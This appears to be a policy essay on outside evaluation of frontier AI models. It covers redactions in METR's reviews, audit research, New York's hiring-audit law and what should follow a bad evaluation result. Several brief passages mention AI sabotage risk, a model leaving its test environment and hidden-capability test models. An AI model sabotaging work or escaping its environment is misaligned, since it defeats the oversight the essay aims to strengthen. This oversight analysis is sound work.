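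**Materiality** is whether a redaction mattered, which the evaluator should have the right to say publicly without the developer's approval. After METR published its GPT-5 evaluation, Sato, of METR, listed the redactions: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of this had affected METR's conclusions. A list like that takes three lines and reveals almost nothing a competitor could use.

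A statement that redactions did not change the conclusions is still weaker than it may sound. The missing evidence might have made the evaluator less certain without changing its conclusions, or might matter greatly to a reader with a different question. The evaluator could also say whether the removed passages would make a typical reader more or less worried. This would help most in cases like METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, from which the company redacted most of the important evidence on some points.

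Delaying a report can hide its findings as effectively as redacting them if it comes out after people have stopped paying attention. A developer may need time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but it has less reason to hold back a capability score that contains no instructions for misuse. The developer and evaluator should agree beforehand on a maximum delay, after which the evaluator publishes the report with any disputed passages redacted. If the evaluation is meant to inform a release decision, the people making that decision need the full findings before they make it, regardless of when the public version comes out.

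### METR's 2025 review of a risk report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by sabotaging Anthropic's work or its customers' work. It then asked METR to review the argument and to comment publicly on what Anthropic planned to remove from the published version.

METR saw the report with and without redactions, along with an internal review by another Anthropic team. It also interviewed staff and got Anthropic's answers to an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5. METR asked, among other things, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. It published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

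METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges the redactions by how much Anthropic removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filtered training data. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text, so readers knew where something was missing and that the rest was intact.

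METR did object to one gap. Anthropic had removed the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that evidence was important to the whole argument. At METR's suggestion, the final version explained that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. METR thought it right to keep the estimate itself private, and said no other redactions were material to its assessment.

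The review also shows how much a report can change between draft and publication. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed some problems in the meantime, and a few of the remaining issues were new. The fixes improved the report, but readers see the company's reasoning only after outsiders have helped to correct it. METR included the earlier numbers, which let readers see how much help the company had needed.

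METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of the reasoning was overconfident. It also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what findings would change the conclusion. STREAM has much the same requirement.

### The Frontier Risk Report

The 2025 review dealt with one company's argument. For its next large project, METR made its own assessment of four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the project as a pilot, with an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March.

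Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR's single public report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the window closed. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made small edits for accuracy or to add information.

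The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluations for approval. METR could therefore decide its own conclusions, but the companies still controlled much of the evidence it could publish to support them.

They could also leave silently at any point before approving the disclosure of their information. This option probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for an untried process, but it can bias what readers see. Suppose that 30% of companies would get a seriously embarrassing result, and half of those would withdraw. Among the companies that stayed, the share with an embarrassing result would be

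0.15 / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 18%

Readers would think the industry was in better shape than it was, even if every sentence in the report were true. An evaluator could correct for this by stating how many companies started the evaluation. But there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had left, and a company that foresaw this might refuse to take part.

METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It did not mark every removal the way Anthropic had in 2025. METR admits that deciding which redactions were important was subjective, and that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims without the report noting it. Readers therefore can't tell from the statement how much was missing or which company removed it.

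METR was unusually frank about how its relationships with the companies affected its work. It depends on their cooperation, and it says this influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to contest. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

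Leaving out claims that one can't defend is good practice, but readers can't check whether METR held claims favorable to the companies to the same standard. Evaluators could write down their standard for including a claim before they see the evidence, and have a colleague who doesn't deal with the companies apply it to favorable and unfavorable claims alike.

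## Making findings count: oversight of developers and evaluators

Even a frank and complete report may change nothing, because an evaluator seldom has any say in what the developer does next. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues surveyed algorithm auditors and found that 80% had recommended changes that never happened.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) look for ways to make outside findings have more effect. They mostly discuss biased or faulty software already in use, and take their evidence from older kinds of inspection, such as audits of company accounts, factories and nursing homes. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. Much depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and what happens after the audit.

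### Obstacles for outside auditors

Auditors who work without a company's permission risk legal trouble. *Outsider Oversight* describes how researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist order while studying Facebook's advertising, and how Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

Auditors who do have permission may see only what the company wants them to see. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that covered the documents for just one of its assessments and included no independent test of its data or models. A company can also ignore an unwelcome result, or use a good one to distract from other problems. Clearview AI advertised its facial recognition as 100% accurate when tested with a civil liberties group's method, while facing lawsuits over how it had collected people's photographs.

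Government testers can miss problems too. The US standards agency, NIST, had tested facial recognition software regularly for years before it measured differences between demographic groups in 2019. It then found that some programs misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

### How other industries arrange audits

*Outsider Oversight* compares 13 audit schemes, ten of them third-party. The table shows five of those ten.

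| What the auditor checks | Who chooses and pays | Auditor | What leads to an audit | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | The company | Private | A regular duty for all companies covered | Required |
| Greenhouse gas reports in California | The company | Private | A regular duty for all companies covered | Required |
| Medical devices | The company | Private | Level of risk | Required |
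| Drugs already on sale | The regulator | Public | Level of risk, or complaints | Not required |
| Nursing homes | The regulator | Public | A regular duty for all homes | Not required |

In all ten third-party schemes, the auditor is either a public body or a private auditor that the company chooses and an official body has accredited, or formally recognised as competent. In most outside evaluations of frontier models, however, the developer chooses a private evaluator that nobody has accredited.

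The evidence mostly favours using complaints to choose where to inspect. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems in their streets, so inspectors who rely on complaints may neglect those areas.

The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence that companies shouldn't choose and pay their own auditors, and studies of other industries support the same conclusion. Drivers tend to stop using emissions-testing stations that fail their cars. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Making companies change auditors regularly might help, but the evidence is mixed, because a new auditor needs time to learn how the company works.

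Companies also prepare for inspections. Patients at 205 English hospitals rated wards cleaner during periods when inspectors visited. A critique of PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory monitoring found that the accounting firm's auditors had missed major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews the auditors received. This is a good reason to worry about OpenAI's list of approved contacts for its embedded assessors.

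Auditors need training as well as access. Food inspectors who looked at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and in a randomised trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Very detailed rules can have the opposite effect if auditors start ticking boxes instead of using their judgement.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is selective and that they treat each feature separately, although one may not work without another. For example, better access might achieve little if the auditor isn't independent. Most of the studies also concern things an inspector can see or measure directly, such as a dirty kitchen or a car's exhaust, which are easier to check than an ability that a model has never used.

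### Adapting the proposal to capability evaluations

*Outsider Oversight* combines its recommendations into a system. A national incident database would show auditors where to look. An oversight board would set standards for auditors, vet them and help them get access. Auditors would then file their results in a registry, so that regulators could act on them and standard-setters could learn from them.

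Incident reports need the most adaptation. People who have lost a job or a benefit can complain about an algorithm, but capability evaluators want to find dangerous abilities before anyone gets hurt. The database would therefore have to collect near misses, such as a model leaving its test environment or a filter failing unnoticed. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered exchanges would both belong in it.

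The number of near misses a developer reports would be a poor basis for choosing which developer to test. Suppose two companies each have ten near misses in a year, and one reports eight while the other reports two. A board that tested the company with more reports would be punishing it for honesty. It would do better to use what the reports describe to decide what to test, and to test every developer near a danger threshold. Regular testing would still be necessary because some abilities may produce no near misses.

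The model for the oversight board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. Congress created it after Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. An AI board could similarly discipline bad evaluators, decide whether developers must periodically change evaluators, and stop evaluators from selling other services to the developers they test. It would also have to choose the evaluator for each job to remove the main conflict of interest.

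Judging an evaluator's skill would be harder than checking its finances. The board could give several evaluators a model with a hidden ability that the board already knew about, and see which of them found it. Researchers have built such models for their own experiments. A deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training, so the test would need to include several kinds. The board would still learn more from the results than from a list of qualifications.

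As an example of how to provide access, Raji and colleagues point to NIST's facial recognition tests, in which companies run their models through a special interface so that NIST can test them without taking a copy. This would work for fixed sets of questions, but long agent tasks and fine-tuning require more access, and the board would have to settle disputes about how much. It could also decide what access an evaluator needs to claim a given level of assurance.

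The board should define the questions narrowly. Raji and colleagues suggest replacing "Is there bias?" with a question about whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of housing law. "Is this model dangerous?" is just as vague. An evaluator could answer more clearly whether the model can break into a certain kind of network without human help, using at most 50 million tokens.

A registry would be especially useful if evaluators had to register each evaluation before starting it, because readers could then see when a company had withdrawn. METR's 2026 pilot allowed companies to withdraw silently. Raji and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving fuller reports to people the board has vetted.

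The PCAOB keeps some criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. A similar grace period would suit weaknesses in safeguards, but 12 months is too long when a developer may replace its best model several times a year. A grace period makes less sense for a dangerous capability, which a developer can guard or restrict but often can't remove.

### Which audits lead to change

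For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in algorithm auditing, interviewed ten leaders in the field and received 152 survey responses. Of the respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit. The table shows some of what auditors said they needed but didn't have.

| Unmet need | Share of 43 auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
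| Power to require changes before deployment | 53% |
| Reports of harm after deployment | 42% |
| The right to publish an audit report | 37% |
| Access to the system's technical inputs | 35% |
| Access to the people who built or deployed it | 23% |

More respondents complained about lacking power over the company's response than about lacking access. The 65% figure comes from only 43 answers. The sample wasn't random, and even if it had been, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. Most respondents were in the United States, and they worked largely on bias and accuracy. But the same problem exists in frontier AI, where developers have recently promised evaluators much more access without promising to act on the findings.

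Of the respondents, 95% wanted audits to be mandatory and 82% wanted companies to be required to disclose at least some of the results. But they ranked accreditation among the lowest of 13 possible policies, though Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommend that governments consider it. One interviewee, the auditor Cathy O'Neil, feared that official definitions of an audit would be too narrow. This is a serious concern for capability evaluation, because a harness or token budget that was good enough last year may now lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do.

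*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) looked at what happened after audits. It collected 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022 and examples from journalism, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies, companies and governments. Academic audits often had no clear effect. Journalists and campaigners had the most visible successes. Reporting by The Markup and ProPublica contributed to a legal settlement that made Facebook stop using one of its tools for targeting housing advertisements. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union got a court to halt algorithmically determined cuts to disabled people's benefits.

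These auditors named a particular system, said what should change and often reached someone with power over the company. Birhane and colleagues think these features matter more than whether the audit happens before or after release. They also found that the effects of audits by consultancies were mostly unclear, partly because clients keep the reports private.

The comparison can't show how often each kind of audit works, because Birhane and colleagues chose prominent journalists and campaigners as examples, and prominent groups tend to be the ones that have succeeded. Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote all three works discussed so far in this section, so they don't come from three separate teams.

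Capability evaluators will also find it hard to copy the journalists and campaigners. Those groups could point to people a system had already harmed, some of whom could sue, but nobody can sue over a biological attack that hasn't happened. A capability evaluator can still make a specific demand, such as "Do not release this model until it refuses these requests under a six-hour expert attack." A company would find it harder to claim it had met this demand than to claim it had "taken the findings seriously".

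### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a government requires outside audits but leaves companies a lot of discretion. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race:

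impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest selection rate of any group)

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American agencies often treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

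For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, as a job applicant might. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

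The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. This may have been rational, because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, whereas an unfavorable audit could help applicants win much more in a discrimination case.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found 116 audits by November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. In this larger set, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Some audits had used randomly generated scores instead of data from real applicants, so their results could not show how the tool treated people.

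Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 50 more people of unknown sex had applied in the example above. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, women would have the higher rate, at 90 out of 150, and the ratio for men would fall from 1 to 0.83. Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest, the figure was 28%.

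The city's enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city agency had checked 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

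The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement under the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The forecast covers the agency's work in general, so hiring tools might not become a priority.

Laws on frontier AI avoid one of these mistakes when they use revenue and training compute to define who must comply, because a company has less room to dispute those numbers than to dispute how much weight it gives a tool. They could still repeat the others if they require an outside evaluation but set no standard for the result, keep no public record and leave enforcement to people who can't recognise a poor test. Companies may then comply on paper and learn very little.

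### What should follow a bad result

The developer and evaluator should agree in advance on what happens after a bad result, because a company about to launch a product will find reasons to dispute the result. The table lists five steps and who could, as of December 2026, force a company to take them.

| Step | Purpose | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| A named senior employee replies in writing | Makes one person responsible | Nobody outside the company, unless its contract with the evaluator requires it |
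| The board or its safety committee hears the evaluator | Gets past managers with a launch to protect | Nobody outside the company, unless the contract requires it |
| A government body receives the finding | Brings in people with legal powers or secret knowledge | California and the EU can require some risk reports, but most results reach officials only if someone sends them |
| The evaluator publishes | Lets customers, investors and lawmakers respond | Usually nobody; the contract decides whether the evaluator may |
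| The company delays or restricts the release | Prevents harm while people investigate | The European Commission, for models on the EU market; no official under the US state laws |

The strongest public powers are in Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine. These powers may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

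In the United States, the company normally makes the final decision on how to respond to a finding. California's law requires large developers to report serious incidents, but a worrying test score isn't an incident if nothing has gone wrong. The White House Accord provides for oversight by an independent board committee, but nobody can enforce it. Transluce's right to take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee comes only from its contract.

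A contract could therefore make delay the default. Suppose that, eight days before launch, biologists judge that a model's answers would help a novice with a difficult stage of making a virus. The evaluator tells the named employee the same day, and the launch is automatically put on hold while a second team repeats the test. The employee has two days to accept the finding or dispute it in writing. The board's safety committee then hears directly from the evaluator and sends the evidence to a government institute that can assess the biology. The launch can go ahead only if the committee votes for it and records its reasons, which the evaluator may publish after removing dangerous details.

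The second test matters because even a good evaluator will sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose that there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model had the ability, and that the test detects a real ability 80% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time. After one alarm, the chance that the ability is real is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

If a second, independent test also indicates danger, the chance rises to about 97%. If the second test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 27%, still much higher than before any testing. A company therefore can't cancel out a bad result with one good one. When the possible harm is as serious as a biological attack, a 27% chance would be a strong reason to keep the safeguards in place and continue testing.

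The main objection to automatic delay is that it gives evaluators a lot of power over a company's business. A careless or hostile evaluator could hold up a valuable product, and developers might respond by choosing evaluators who never find anything. A short limit on the delay would limit the harm from a mistake. Having an outside body choose the evaluator would keep developers from picking lenient ones, though they may not accept both conditions voluntarily.

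### Licensed private auditors or government testers

Some lawmakers want private evaluators to test AI models under a government licence, as in the discussion draft before the US Congress. The alternative is for government staff to do the testing.

The best argument for private evaluators is capacity. They can hire quickly, pay more than a public agency and try different methods, and a developer can't avoid all of them by winning over one office. Public supervision can also improve private work. *Outsider Oversight* cites evidence that PCAOB inspections led some low-quality audit firms to leave the market, and that firms the board could inspect did better audits than those it wasn't allowed to inspect.

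Licensing is stricter than accreditation because nobody may do the work without the government's permission. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation, mainly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of workers and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. Frontier AI has so few capable evaluators that a demanding licence could leave some models untested. But if a law lets an evaluator's finding stop a release, the government will need some way to remove evaluators who abuse that power, and it can do this by revoking their licences.

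The best argument for government testing is that officials don't need the developer's business. They can use secret information about weapons, and a law can give them the right to demand a model and act on the result. Private auditing also tends to develop around the interests of the firms that sell it. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's books, also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a lucrative client.

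Governments can build the necessary skill, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its Zero Energy range, but New York's experience shows that they don't always do so. They need it just as much under a system of private auditors, who can add to the government's expertise but can't replace it. An agency that finds one problem where another office finds at least 17 can't tell good auditors from bad ones, so its licence would mean little.

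A sensible division of work would be for a public body to test hacking and weapons capabilities itself and assign other tests to accredited private evaluators. It could pay these evaluators from a fund that all developers contribute to, and repeat a random sample of their tests. Unaccredited evaluators should still be free to test public models and publish what they find, because the official testers will miss things.
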